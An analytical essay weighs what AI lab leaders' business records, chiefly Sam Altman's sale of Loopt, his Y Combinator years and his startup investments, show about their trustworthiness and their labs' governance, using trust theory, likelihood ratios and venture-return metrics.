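# What an AI lab leader's startup record shows about the lab's governance and trustworthiness

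## What is being judged, and what would count as evidence

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their leaders had business careers first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded a startup, led a well-known backer of startups and personally invested in others. Elon Musk already ran SpaceX and Tesla when he founded xAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came from research posts instead. Admirers and critics both treat a leader's track record, meaning the documented results of earlier ventures, investments and leadership posts, as evidence about whether outsiders can rely on the leader and about the lab's governance. Governance here means the rules, bodies and powers that determine who directs the lab, who can overrule its leader and who receives which information.

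Altman drew this kind of inference about himself in a September 2026 interview with Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator, which has backed thousands of startups. Sataua (2026) reports in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* that Altman said the job had taught him "how to govern versus run as an executive", and that he now considers this a very important lesson for OpenAI. Y Combinator owned only a small part of each startup. Altman could tell founders that they were making a mistake and hurting the community, but he could not order them to stop. "At best you can govern," he said, "you don't get to, like, rule." He sees a similar problem at OpenAI in the competing demands of governments, investors and the rest of the industry.

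This is plausible. Persuading people one cannot command is a skill, and five years at Y Combinator would give anyone plenty of practice. (The stronger claim, that the job "prepared him" for such demands, is Fortune's wording.) But a chief executive can command his own staff, and outsiders worry most about the decisions where he has that power. Learning to govern others is also weak evidence of a person's willingness to be overruled.

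Altman also promised in the interview that if safety required a slowdown, he would tell OpenAI's investors that the decision was "extremely against your financial interest right now". He called the choice "not a hard decision". Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, adds that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development. Y Combinator is an unlikely source of evidence on whether he would stand up to investors, because he was the investor there.

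### Who relies on a record

An investor mostly wants to know whether the company will be worth more later, so a record of building valuable companies is fairly relevant. An investor who spreads money over many companies can also survive being wrong about one. A board of directors has a harder problem, because it can usually dismiss the chief executive but learns about the company largely through that person. Its members therefore need to know whether the chief executive will bring them bad news. Journalists have the more modest task of checking whether the sale or the investment return happened as the leader says, which matters because other people will repeat their account.

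Officials have to decide how much to rely on a lab's word. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman holds that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control it. Officials also need to know what the company will do when a rival is ahead and the case for control is weak.

Members of the public usually have no shares and no vote, so they need to know whether the leader will consider their interests even though he owes them nothing. Many doubt that tech leaders will. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from November 2026 in which 33% of US adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interests, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. Younger adults are harsher about individual leaders.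 *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC poll of just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, in which 69% did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives listed, at 35%.

### How startups, funds and accelerators work

A startup often spends more than it earns for years, and it commonly covers the gap by selling new shares. Suppose two founders own all of a new company. An investor pays $1 million for new shares that make up 20% of it, which values the company at $5 million. A year later, a second investor pays $10 million for another 20%, which values it at $50 million. The new shares reduce everyone else's stake by a fifth, so the founders go from 80% to 64% and the first investor from 20% to 16%. That 16% is now worth $8 million on paper, so the first investor's multiple, the value of the investment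 divided by the money put in, is 8.

So far nobody has any money back. The return is unrealised: it is an estimate, and it rests on the price that one buyer agreed to pay for one slice. It becomes a realised return when cash reaches the investor, usually through an exit, which is the sale of the company or its listing on a stock market. If a buyer pays $200 million for the whole company, the first investor collects $32 million and the founders share $128 million. (Real companies also set shares aside for staff, which this example ignores.)

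An exit can also be worth very little to the founders. Startup investors typically hold preferred shares, which entitle them to take their money out first. If the company in the example sells for $11 million, the two investors can take all of it and leave the founders with nothing. The founders can still truthfully say that they sold their company. Because selling a company covers such a wide range of outcomes, a founder's sale can still be seen as a failure. Altman sold his first startup, Loopt, and the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* later called it a failure.

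A venture fund buys such stakes with money that pension funds, university endowments and rich families commit for about ten years. The managers choose the companies, charge an annual fee (2% is common) and keep part of any profit, often a fifth. Many of the companies return little or nothing, so a few large winners have to make up for the rest. A manager's results therefore depend heavily on getting into those few, and the most sought-after startups can choose their investors. Outsiders find it hard to tell good judgement from deal access, which is the chance to invest in promising startups that other investors are not offered.

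Y Combinator is an accelerator. It takes in very young companies in groups, gives each a modest sum and about three months of advice in exchange for a small stake (around 7% in Altman's time), and then introduces them to investors. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, recorded while he still ran the firm, Altman said it differed from venture capital firms more in its brand, its community and the way it improved as it grew than in how it identified talent. If he was right, any competent president who took over Y Combinator would have had some of the same success.

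### Trust and trustworthiness

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a 2013 talk, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that the sensible reply to being asked whether you trust fishmongers is "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach small children to read but not to drive the school minibus. She considers opinion polls very bad guides because they erase this kind of judgement. *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question YouGov poll about the heads of major AI companies, has this fault because its question is about trustworthiness "in general". CNBC's wording, "to act responsibly on AI", is somewhat better because it is narrower.

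O'Neill's larger point is that trust is a response, while trustworthiness is what people have to judge. The 69% figure is therefore good evidence of how young Americans regard Altman, but very weak evidence of whether he is trustworthy. O'Neill also argues that more trust is not a sensible aim, citing the people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and placed their savings with him.

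*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. It divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence (goodwill). The paper reviews earlier research and proposes this model without testing it, but the division is useful for sorting evidence.

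Competence is specific to a domain. Mayer and colleagues give the example of someone who has strong technical skills but whom nobody would send to meet an important customer. Similarly, a large exit may well show that a founder can raise money, hire and sell, but that founder could still be poor at deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Integrity, in their account, means keeping to principles that the person doing the trusting finds acceptable. Consistency alone is not enough, since someone who puts profit above everything else may be entirely consistent. The evidence they list includes the consistency of past actions, credible reports from third parties, and the match between a person's words and deeds, but not a company's sale price.

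Goodwill is a wish to do good to the person placing the trust, apart from any profit in it, and someone can feel it towards some people and not others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a manager who looks after one favoured employee at other people's expense, and that employee can honestly report great kindness. Similarly, a founder whom Altman helped at Y Combinator can testify to his goodwill towards founders, and that testimony may be true without showing how he would treat the public.

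Each of the three can vary independently of the others, on this model, so proof of competence cannot fill a gap in integrity.

O'Neill's own list is competence, honesty and reliability, without goodwill. Some trust doesn't require goodwill. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions. But a lab makes many decisions that nobody foresaw when it published its commitments, and in those cases the public depends on whether the people in charge care what happens to it. That seems reason enough to keep goodwill on the list, although it is probably the hardest of the three to observe from a distance. Mayer and colleagues expect people to rely on integrity early in a relationship, before they have had the dealings that would reveal benevolence. Most of the public will never have such dealings with the head of an AI lab.

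Someone can also supply evidence of trustworthiness, as the sock shop does by offering refunds. Refunds make the shop vulnerable to its customers, and O'Neill counts that vulnerability as very good evidence. A lab leader could do something similar by giving other people real power to check or stop him.

### The leader and the lab

Such a power would belong to the organisation and would ideally outlast the person who granted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats trust between people as the dominant case and trust in groups and institutions as a separate topic. In a doctoral thesis, Clark (2024) asks how something like a business can be trustworthy at all, and ties part of the answer to an obligation that arises when someone offers their reliability to others as a reason. Altman made roughly this sort of offer on OpenAI's behalf when he told Fortune that it should be "reliable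 partners to the world", but the evidence about Y Combinator concerns him personally.

A trustworthy leader can head an untrustworthy lab. The leader may make a safety commitment sincerely but then lose a dispute with the board or investors, or leave, and a successor may not feel bound by the commitment. Staff several levels down may also cut corners and not report it.

A lab might also behave well under a leader nobody should trust, if its directors get accurate information and can dismiss the chief executive, and its staff can report problems safely. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trusting each other when some outside control would punish deceit. Amodei announced one arrangement of this kind in September 2026, which Shontell also reports. He committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company. If the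 access is as good as it sounds, outsiders will have to take less on Amodei's word.

A leader's character and a lab's governance are hard to separate for long, however, because a chief executive hires the senior staff, often has a say in who joins the board, and controls much of what directors see. A leader with poor integrity can weaken good rules over a few years, so character still matters in a lab with strong checks. OpenAI's checks are hard to assess at a glance, given what Altman calls its "incredibly complicated structure".

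### How far a piece of evidence should move anyone

A base rate is how often something occurs in a whole group, and it gives the starting odds for an individual about whom nothing else is known. A likelihood ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is when a claim is true than when it is false. Multiplying the starting odds of the claim by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose 100 founders now run labs, and each has promised to delay a profitable product if it proves unsafe. All the numbers are invented.

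| | All founders | Had a large exit | Had kept an earlier promise at real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would keep the promise | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Would break it | 40 | 16 | 4 |

The base rate of promise-keeping is 60%, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Half of the promise-keepers had a large exit (30 of 60), as did 40% of the promise-breakers (16 of 40). The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.4, or 1.25, so learning that a founder had a large exit raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.875. Of the 46 founders with a large exit, 30 would keep the promise, or about 65%, which is five percentage points above the base rate.

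The same calculation applies when critics hold a failed startup against a leader. Of the 54 founders without a large exit, 30 (about 56%) would keep their word, so the failure barely counts against a leader.

In the last column, half of the promise-keepers had kept an earlier promise that required real sacrifice, compared with a tenth of the promise-breakers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. Of the 34 founders with that history, 30 would keep the new promise, or about 88%. In this example, such a history is far better evidence than a nine-figure sale, though it sounds much less impressive.

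Nobody has a table like this for real lab leaders, because there are too few of them and few have faced the test in public. The method still helps avoid some common mistakes. If every candidate for a post has a large exit, the exit cannot distinguish between them, and its likelihood ratio within that group is 1. Likelihood ratios can also be simply multiplied together only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so a big sale, a magazine profile praising the sale and an investor's tribute that repeats the profile should count roughly as one piece of evidence. The ratio also depends on the claim being tested, so the same exit might have a high ratio for "can build a large company" and a ratio close to 1 for "tells the board the truth".

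Even a rough estimate of how strongly a startup record counts as evidence requires knowing what the exits and investments returned, how much of that was luck or access, and how much of the credit belongs to the leader. It is worth asking whether business success has any bearing on honesty only after those facts are established. More direct evidence comes next, from the leader's conduct in earlier posts, who can overrule or remove the leader now, and what the lab did after making its promises.

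## Checking what an early exit was worth and what it predicts

Loopt, a phone app for sharing one's location with friends, is the only company Altman founded and sold before he helped start OpenAI. According to Fortune (2023), he dropped out of Stanford in 2005 to work on it, and it joined Y Combinator's first group of startups. Green Dot, which sells prepaid debit cards, bought it in March 2012. Green Dot was listed on the New York Stock Exchange and had to publish accounts, so outsiders can check this sale more closely than most.

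### What Green Dot paid for Loopt

Green Dot (2012) announced a price of $43.4 million in cash for Loopt. About $9.8 million of that was for a retention pool, which key employees had to earn by staying on to work for Green Dot, so it was not a return on anyone's shares. Green Dot's *2012-03-31 Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, shows that the company paid approximately $33.6 million for all of Loopt's shares and committed the $9.8 million separately.

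Whether $33.6 million was a good result depends on how much investors had put in, and the two figures published that month are far apart. Primack (2012) wrote in a Fortune deal round-up that Loopt had raised "over $30 million" from Y Combinator and the venture firms New Enterprise Associates (NEA) and Sequoia Capital. The Next Web's *Green Dot acquires location-based services company Loopt for $43.4 million in cash* (2012) gives $17 million, a figure from the startup database Crunchbase.

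| Multiple of the money raised | If Loopt raised $30 million | If Loopt raised $17 million |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the shares ($33.6 million) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Headline price ($43.4 million) | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The top row is the one to use. If investors had put in all $30 million at the start, a multiple of 1.1 after seven years would mean a gain of less than 2% a year. If they had put in only $17 million, the gain would be about 10% a year. They paid in stages, so the true yearly rates would be somewhat higher. Both multiples also overstate the investors' return, because founders and employees owned some of the shares and could claim part of the sale price.

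Primack's figure is probably closer to the truth, since a database that misses a funding round gives too low a total. But he is not fully reliable, because he wrote in the same item that the parties had disclosed no financial terms, five days after Green Dot announced them. The buyer probably paid a little more than investors had put in, or at best about twice as much.

Green Dot's cash-flow statement also shows that it spent $32.1 million on Loopt, net of the cash that came with the company, which suggests that Loopt had about $1.5 million in the bank when it sold. Ohanian (2012), in *Loopt (YC S05) acquired by Green Dot for $43.4M*, counted 30 employees. A payroll of that size would use up $1.5 million within months, so Altman may well have been choosing between this sale and another round of fundraising. This is an inference, and the timing of payments could explain part of the $1.5 million.

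Green Dot did not want Loopt's app. Ohanian, writing for Y Combinator, reported that Loopt's products would shut down and that its staff would become Green Dot's mobile development team in Silicon Valley. Green Dot also got some patents. In its first accounts after the sale, it recorded $30.7 million of the price as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot match to identifiable assets such as cash or software. The entry is less damning than it looks because it was provisional. The sale had closed just before the end of the quarter, and Green Dot had not finished valuing what it had bought.

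Green Dot, which bought Loopt for $43 million, told shareholders in its review of 2012 that it had finished integrating the company. It said this had given it what it believed was the most advanced mobile banking technology of any American bank, citing GoBank, a new banking service then in testing, as an example. Companies rarely tell shareholders that an acquisition was a waste of money, so this praise should be given less weight. Still, it is some evidence that Altman had hired capable engineers, which counts towards his competence even though the product failed.

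Loopt and its buyer also shared an investor. Sequoia Capital's *Green Dot* dates its partnership with the buyer to 2003, two years before Loopt existed. A shared investor can introduce two companies that suit each other, or help a struggling startup get a better deal than an unconnected buyer would offer. The public record doesn't show which happened here, but the price is weaker evidence of Loopt's value than the winning bid in an open auction would be.

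### Who gained from the sale

A company's price is also a poor guide to what its founder received, because investors have a right, called a liquidation preference, to take their money out first. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) point out in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* that almost all venture financings use convertible preferred shares, which an investor can exchange for ordinary ones.

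With a non-participating preference, the investor either takes its money back or converts to ordinary shares and takes a percentage of the price. With a participating preference, the investor takes its money back and then a percentage of whatever remains. Loopt's terms are not public. If its investors owned 60% of the shares and all had the same terms, founders and employees would have shared the following amounts out of the $33.6 million.

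| Investors' terms | If they put in $30 million | If they put in $17 million |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | $13.4 million | $13.4 million |
| Non-participating preference | $3.6 million | $13.4 million |
| Participating preference | $1.4 million | $6.6 million |

In the middle row, investors who had put in $30 million would take their money back, because 60% of the price is only $20.2 million. Investors who had put in $17 million would do better to convert. The founders' and employees' share of the same sale therefore varies almost tenfold depending on terms that outsiders cannot see, and Altman would have received only part of that share.

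The retention pool may have been worth more to the staff than their shares were. When investors' liquidation preferences would take most of the sale price, a buyer can use retention pay to give employees a reason to accept the deal. Green Dot did not publicly name the people who shared the pool, so we can't tell whether it used the pool this way at Loopt or how much of the money went to Altman.

Later summaries omit all of this detail. NEA's *Mobile social mapping service using GPS and other location based technology*, the firm's portfolio entry for Loopt, lists the company as "Acquired", with no price or return. Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) includes a short biography that mentions the acquisition in the same way. Altman himself has been franker in remarks quoted by Fortune, saying that he walked away "pretty unhappy" and that "failure always sucks".

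### Other leaders' earlier ventures

The same checks apply to the heads of other labs. Altman's investments and DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund need different checks, because an investor's record consists of many bets. The table gives press estimates where a buyer did not publish the price.

| Leader | Earlier venture | What happened | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI) | Zip2, online city guides | Compaq bought it in 1999 for about $307 million | Musk owned about 7% and received about $22 million |
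| | X.com, later PayPal | It merged with a rival in 2000 and listed in 2002; eBay then bought it for about $1.5 billion in shares | The board replaced Musk as chief executive in 2000, but he kept a large stake |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Elixir Studios, video games | It closed in 2005 after releasing two games | No exit |
| | DeepMind | Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $400 million to $650 million | This is the lab he still leads, so it is hardly a separate record |
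| Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence) | DNNresearch | Google bought it in 2013 for a reported $44 million | It had three people and no product |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI) | Inflection AI | Microsoft hired him and most of the staff in 2024 and paid a reported $650 million, mainly for a licence | Microsoft did not buy the company, which had raised about $1.5 billion |
| Alexandr Wang (Meta) | Scale AI, data for training AI | Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% in 2025 and hired him | A partial sale; Scale AI remained a separate company |
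| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | None | He did research at Baidu, Google and OpenAI | No exit to check |

DNNresearch sold for almost exactly Loopt's headline price, but it was only months old, and its three founders, including Sutskever, had no venture investors to repay. Google was paying for the three researchers, whose work on image recognition had just astonished their field, and it had to outbid other companies for such scarce talent. Loopt's sale, which looks similar in a list of exits, ended seven years of work on a product that the buyer closed.

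The most recent deals are also hard to classify as exits. Suleyman left Inflection with most of its staff, but the company was not sold, and shareholders in Wang's company collected billions without selling control. A database that records only whether a startup was acquired could count either deal as an exit or leave it out.

The table cannot establish a pattern, such as an early sale followed by a leading lab, because everyone in it already helps run a prominent AI company. It leaves out the founders who achieved nothing, whether or not they had an exit. To learn what an exit predicts, researchers have to start with a large group of founders and follow all of them.

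### Do successful founders succeed again?

Gompers and colleagues used Venture Source, a database of venture-backed companies. Their sample has 8,753 founders and 3,796 companies, and most of the founders joined between 1986 and 2000. Of the founders, 708 started more than one company in the data, which gave the researchers 1,037 later ventures to study. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by December 2007.

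Successful founders may differ from others in ways unrelated to their records, such as working in a better industry or attracting better investors. The researchers therefore used a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes that estimates how the chance of success changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. They controlled for industry, year, location, the company's age and stage, the funding round, and the venture firm's experience. The table below shows the model's estimates as both chances and odds.

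| Founder's history | Chance that the next company succeeds | Odds | Odds compared with a first-timer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier company succeeded | 30.3% | 0.43 | 1.65 |
| Earlier company failed | 21.8% | 0.28 | 1.06 |
| No earlier company | 20.9% | 0.26 | 1 |

Other versions of these numbers exist. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a summary by Lerner, one of the four researchers, gives 30%, 20% and 18% in the same order, which would make an earlier winner's odds almost twice a first-timer's. The January 2009 draft of *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues) and the published article both give 30%, 22% and 21%, so those figures are safer. When the researchers counted companies instead of individual founders, they got 30.7%, 21.3% and 17.1%. Earlier winners do better in every version, and the likelihood ratio is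 between 1.6 and a little over 2.

That is a real advantage, though about 70% of founders who had succeeded before still failed to take their next company public. Experience alone made little difference, since founders who had failed before did about as well as first-time founders. The researchers suspect that the worst of the failed founders could not raise money again and dropped out of the data. If so, an earlier failure is a worse sign than the table suggests, but investors have already screened out many of the weakest founders by the time the others get a second chance.

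### Skill, or a reputation for skill

Gompers and colleagues think founders' success is partly due to skill, and they tried to find out what that skill was. They split each founder's first result into two parts. The first, which they called market timing, was the success rate of other startups in the same industry and year. This rate varied widely: 52% of computer companies founded in 1983 went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The second, which they called managerial skill, was how much better or worse the founder did than that rate would predict.

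Founders' timing and managerial skill in their first company both predicted later success. Those at the 75th percentile for timing, meaning they had started in a favourable industry and year, had a 30.5% chance of succeeding with their next company, compared with 23.7% for those at the 25th percentile. For managerial skill, the figures were 30.5% and 23.4%. Founders who timed their first company well also tended to time the next one well, which the researchers argue would not happen if good timing were luck.

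This last argument is weaker than it looks. About 61% of second ventures were in the same industry as the first, and the sample runs through the internet boom of the late 1990s. A founder who started one internet company in 1994 and another in 1998 would seem to have excellent timing twice, just by staying in the same industry. When the researchers controlled for both industry and year, the persistence in timing shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that it was concentrated in a few industries and years, mainly the internet and biotechnology.

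They also propose another mechanism, which matters more for judging a leader. Founders with good timing went on to outperform their industry peers as well, and Gompers and colleagues suggest that reputation was the reason. Engineers are more willing to join a startup, and customers to depend on one, when they expect others to commit too, and a founder's earlier success gives them all reason to expect it. The new company then gets better staff, more patient customers and easier funding, which make it more likely to succeed. This could happen even if the first success had been pure luck, but the researchers think that winners are somewhat better to begin with and that reputation amplifies the difference.

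Some of their other results fit either explanation. Experienced venture firms did much better than inexperienced ones when they backed first-time founders (20.9% against 14.3%) or founders who had failed (25.9% against 17.7%), but only slightly better with founders who had already succeeded (32.2% against 31.6%). Successful founders may be skilled enough not to need an experienced firm's help, or they may already have the contacts and credibility it would bring. Wealth seems a less likely explanation, because founders with a past success did not delay raising outside money, as they could have if they were funding their companies themselves.

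More puzzlingly, investors did not pay more for shares in the companies of previously successful founders, despite their better odds of success. Gompers and colleagues do not explain why.

If reputation partly explains why founders who have succeeded before do so again, the difference between 30% and 21% overstates how much better they are at running companies. That matters to a board assessing its chief executive's judgement, though not to an investor, who earns just as much when a company succeeds on its founder's reputation. A famous founder may attract money and researchers to an AI lab largely because of that fame.

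### What an earlier exit predicts in newer data

The Gompers sample ends in 2000. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) uses a more recent sample to test whether AI models can pick successful founders. It contains 9,000 anonymous founder profiles, most of them of people who started American companies between 2010 and 2018. *VCBench* defines success much more strictly, as a sale or listing that valued the company at more than $500 million, or more than $500 million raised. A failure was a company that started with $100,000 to $4 million and had no exit or substantial further funding within eight years.

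Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, analysed the public half of the data in April 2026. Of its 4,500 founders, 405 (9%) succeeded. Ihlamur used 3,600 of the founders to develop the model and the other 900 to check it. Among the 3,600, 8.5% of founders with no earlier exit succeeded, compared with 22.8% of those with one exit and 60% of those with two.

The 60% success rate is less impressive because it appears to describe only five founders. Ihlamur reports that 106 founders in this group had at least one exit and that 24.5% of them, or 26 people, succeeded. The percentages fit 23 successes among 101 founders with one exit, and 3 among 5 founders with two. If that reconstruction is right, one different outcome would have changed the 60% to 40% or 80%.

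The 106 founders are enough for a rough likelihood ratio. The 3,600 founders include 324 who succeeded and 3,276 who failed.

- Of the 324 successes, 26 had an earlier exit, or 8.0%.
- Of the 3,276 failures, 80 had an earlier exit, or 2.4%.
- The likelihood ratio is 8.0 divided by 2.4, or about 3.3.

An earlier exit was therefore about 3.3 times as common among founders who went on to build a very large company as among other founders. Ihlamur's score for the same rule on the 900 founders he had set aside implies that it picked 36 of them and that 13 of those picks were correct, which would give a ratio of nearly 6. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from below 3 to about 6.

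Even a high ratio leaves most founders with poor odds. Chen and colleagues deliberately included a larger share of successes than the real-world rate, which they put at 1.9%. Multiplying odds of 0.019 by 3.3 gives about 0.064, or a 6% chance. That is close to the 5.6% success rate they report for leading venture firms' picks, and better than Y Combinator's 3.2%. But about 94 of every 100 founders with an earlier exit would still fall short of the $500 million mark.

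Most successful founders had no earlier exit. Ihlamur puts their share at 84%, but that figure is based on only 81 successful founders in the group he had set aside, 68 of whom had no earlier exit. Among the 324 successful founders behind the other figures here, 298, or 92%, had none. The larger group is the better guide, but in both groups Amodei, who had no earlier company, would be in the large majority.

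Ihlamur found little else in a career history that would identify the rest. He ran more than 120 experiments with data on education, seniority, employers and changes of industry. When the organisers tested his final model on the other 4,500 founders, it identified 73 of the 405 successes and wrongly picked 151 founders who had failed. Some of what he tried made the predictions worse, including a rule that favoured science and engineering graduates of top universities who had held a founder's role. He suggests the missing information lies outside a founder's career, in things like the idea, the timing, the rest of the team and the state of the market.

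### Where Loopt fits

How Loopt counts depends on whose definition one uses.

| Measure | What qualifies | Loopt |
|---|---|---|
| Ihlamur's record of earlier exits | Any sale or stock-market listing | An exit |
| Success in Gompers and colleagues | A listing, or a filing for one | Not a success |
| Success in VCBench | A sale or listing above $500 million, or more than $500 million raised | Not a success |

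Ihlamur's measure puts Altman, as he left Loopt, in the small group whose odds of success were about three times the starting odds. Gompers and colleagues would class him as having failed, with about the same chances as a beginner. They also ran their analysis counting acquisitions above $50 million as successes, but Loopt sold for slightly less than that. Their results were similar when they counted every acquisition or merger, which would include Loopt. VCBench would count Loopt as neither a success nor a failure and exclude it from the data, because it sold within eight years for far less than $500 million.

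Musk's record depends just as much on how success is defined. Zip2 sold for about seven times as much as Loopt, but it is a failure if only stock market listings count as successes.

Investors' own rules of thumb have the same difficulty. For *Rule Forest*, Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked a venture investor to write yes-or-no questions for predicting which founders would succeed. One question is whether the founder has sold a startup for more than $50 million, and for Loopt the answer is no. The answer is probably yes to another question, whether a reputable public company acquired the founder's startup. Adding eight such questions raised the share of correct picks from about 10% to 16%, although the researchers could not rule out chance.

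For a sale of Loopt's size, a ratio well below 3.3 seems right. Ihlamur's group of founders with an exit mixes small sales with enormous ones, and the enormous ones probably account for much of the group's success. Chen and colleagues traced AI models' unusually good results on one portion of VCBench to a concentration of founders with extreme records, such as earlier exits above $500 million. A sale that roughly returned the investors' money should change an estimate of a founder's chances much less than an exit of that size would, perhaps hardly at all.

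Someone deciding in 2012 whether to back Altman's next company could have made some use of these ratios. Today OpenAI's results are far better evidence of whether he can build a large company, and Loopt adds almost nothing to them.

These ratios also apply only to commercial success, which the studies measure by stock-market listings, sale prices or money raised. The researchers did not record whether a founder gave directors accurate information, kept a promise that seriously hurt their own interests or accepted being overruled. They would therefore class a founder who misled the board all the way to a listing as a success and one who honestly told investors that the product did not work, and returned their remaining money, as a failure.

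## Reading fund returns and investment hit rates

Altman sold one company, Loopt, before OpenAI, but he has invested in hundreds. Luck should matter less across hundreds of investments than in a single sale, so his investment record could be much better evidence of skill. But investors can report their results in several ways, and the same portfolio can look superb by one measure and poor by another.

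### One small fund

Suppose outside investors pay $10 million into a venture fund. Over ten years its managers take $2 million in fees and put the other $8 million into ten startups, $800,000 in each. Six of the startups fail, three return exactly what the fund paid, and one returns 27 times its cost, or $21.6 million, so the fund collects $24 million in total.

The gross multiple is that $24 million divided by the $8 million that went into startups, or 3. The net multiple is the amount the outside investors receive divided by the $10 million they paid in. The managers keep a fifth of the $14 million profit, or $2.8 million, so the investors receive $21.2 million and the net multiple is 2.12.

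Now suppose the managers have not yet sold the winner. Investors have received only the $2.4 million from the three startups that broke even, so the realised multiple, or DPI (distributions to paid-in capital), is 0.24. The other 1.88 is an estimate of what investors would receive from selling the winner, after the managers' share. The fund can report a net multiple of 2.12 even though it has returned only about a quarter of its investors' original money.

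Multiples also don't show how long the money was invested. The usual annual measure is the internal rate of return (IRR), the yearly interest rate a savings account would need to turn the same deposits into the same withdrawals. If the investors pay in everything at the start and get $21.2 million back after ten years, the IRR is 7.8%. If they get it back after five years, the IRR is 16.2%. Over short periods, the IRR can be absurdly high. If a new funding round raises the value of a stake by 50% after six months, the IRR is 125%, even though the investors have received no money.

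The venture firm BlueYard Capital told the industry newsletter Newcomer that its €111 million fund from 2016 had an IRR of 76% gross and 49% net, and had paid back 3.4 times what investors put in. The 3.4 is the most convincing number because it counts only what investors have received. Few firms publish this much, and a firm with poor results has little reason to. Newcomer warned in an analysis of a Texas endowment's holdings that IRRs for recent funds mostly reflect higher valuations of private companies and would drop substantially in a downturn.

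### How one winner or one date changes the result

A hit rate is the share of investments that pass some threshold, such as a tenfold return. The fund above has a hit rate of 10%. In the table, only the result of its best startup changes.

| The best startup returns | Gross multiple | Net multiple | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 10 times its cost | 1.3 | 1.03 | 10% |
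| 27 times its cost | 3.0 | 2.12 | 10% |
| 100 times its cost | 10.3 | 6.79 | 10% |

With the same 10% hit rate, investors can barely get their money back or make almost seven times as much.

Real funds can depend just as heavily on a few investments. *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of Thrive's funds had grown to about $3.7 billion through its investments in OpenAI and SpaceX. Thrive was selling part of its OpenAI stake, which turns some of that estimated value into cash. The Economist's *Silicon Valley’s unicorn hunters Sam Altman and David Sacks* describes an investor at Maven Ventures whose very high returns came mostly from Embark Trucks, a self-driving company that later went bust, though such an investment still pays very well for anyone who sells in time.

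The measurement date can affect a fund's reported return as much as the winning investment does. Situational Awareness, an AI-themed hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner founded in 2024, lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026. It was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to *7月差点爆仓，三季度再亏65%！这位AI明星投资人还要继续豪赌* (2026), in which the Chinese finance site JRJ (金融界) relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The two figures imply a gain of about 440% in the first half of the year. Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had come close to collapse that summer, so the June figure would have been a very poor guide to how well he managed risk.

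### Altman's 322 early bets

The best-known statistic about Altman as an investor comes from TRAC, a small venture firm that looks for startups by tracking their early backers. The Economist reported in January 2025 that TRAC had counted 322 early-stage investments by Altman. TRAC estimated that 28% of them, about 90, were worth at least ten times their cost, and that 27 had become unicorns (startups worth more than $1 billion). David Sacks, the investor who became Donald Trump's AI adviser, had almost the same hit rate, 27%, on 92 investments. TRAC puts both men in an elite group of about 250, which also includes Musk.

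If Altman had put the same amount into each startup, the 90 hits alone would give a very good gross multiple of at least 2.8, even with every other investment at zero. But his investments varied enormously in size. He invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on extending the human lifespan, and led a $500 million round for Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company. He told MIT Technology Review that he had put essentially all his liquid wealth into those two. Investing $100,000 in each of 320 startups would take $32 million, less than a fifth of what he put into Retro. His overall return may depend far more on a couple of companies than on the other three hundred.

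TRAC also values stakes as if their owners could sell them at current prices. For a private startup, that price may come from a funding round a few years ago. Joe Aaron, TRAC's co-founder, admits the data are patchy. The gaps probably inflate investors' hit rates, since a startup that fails before announcing a funding round is easy to miss. If TRAC missed 100 failed investments, Altman's hit rate would be 21% instead of 28%. The rate would fall to 10% only if TRAC had missed nearly 580, which seems unlikely.

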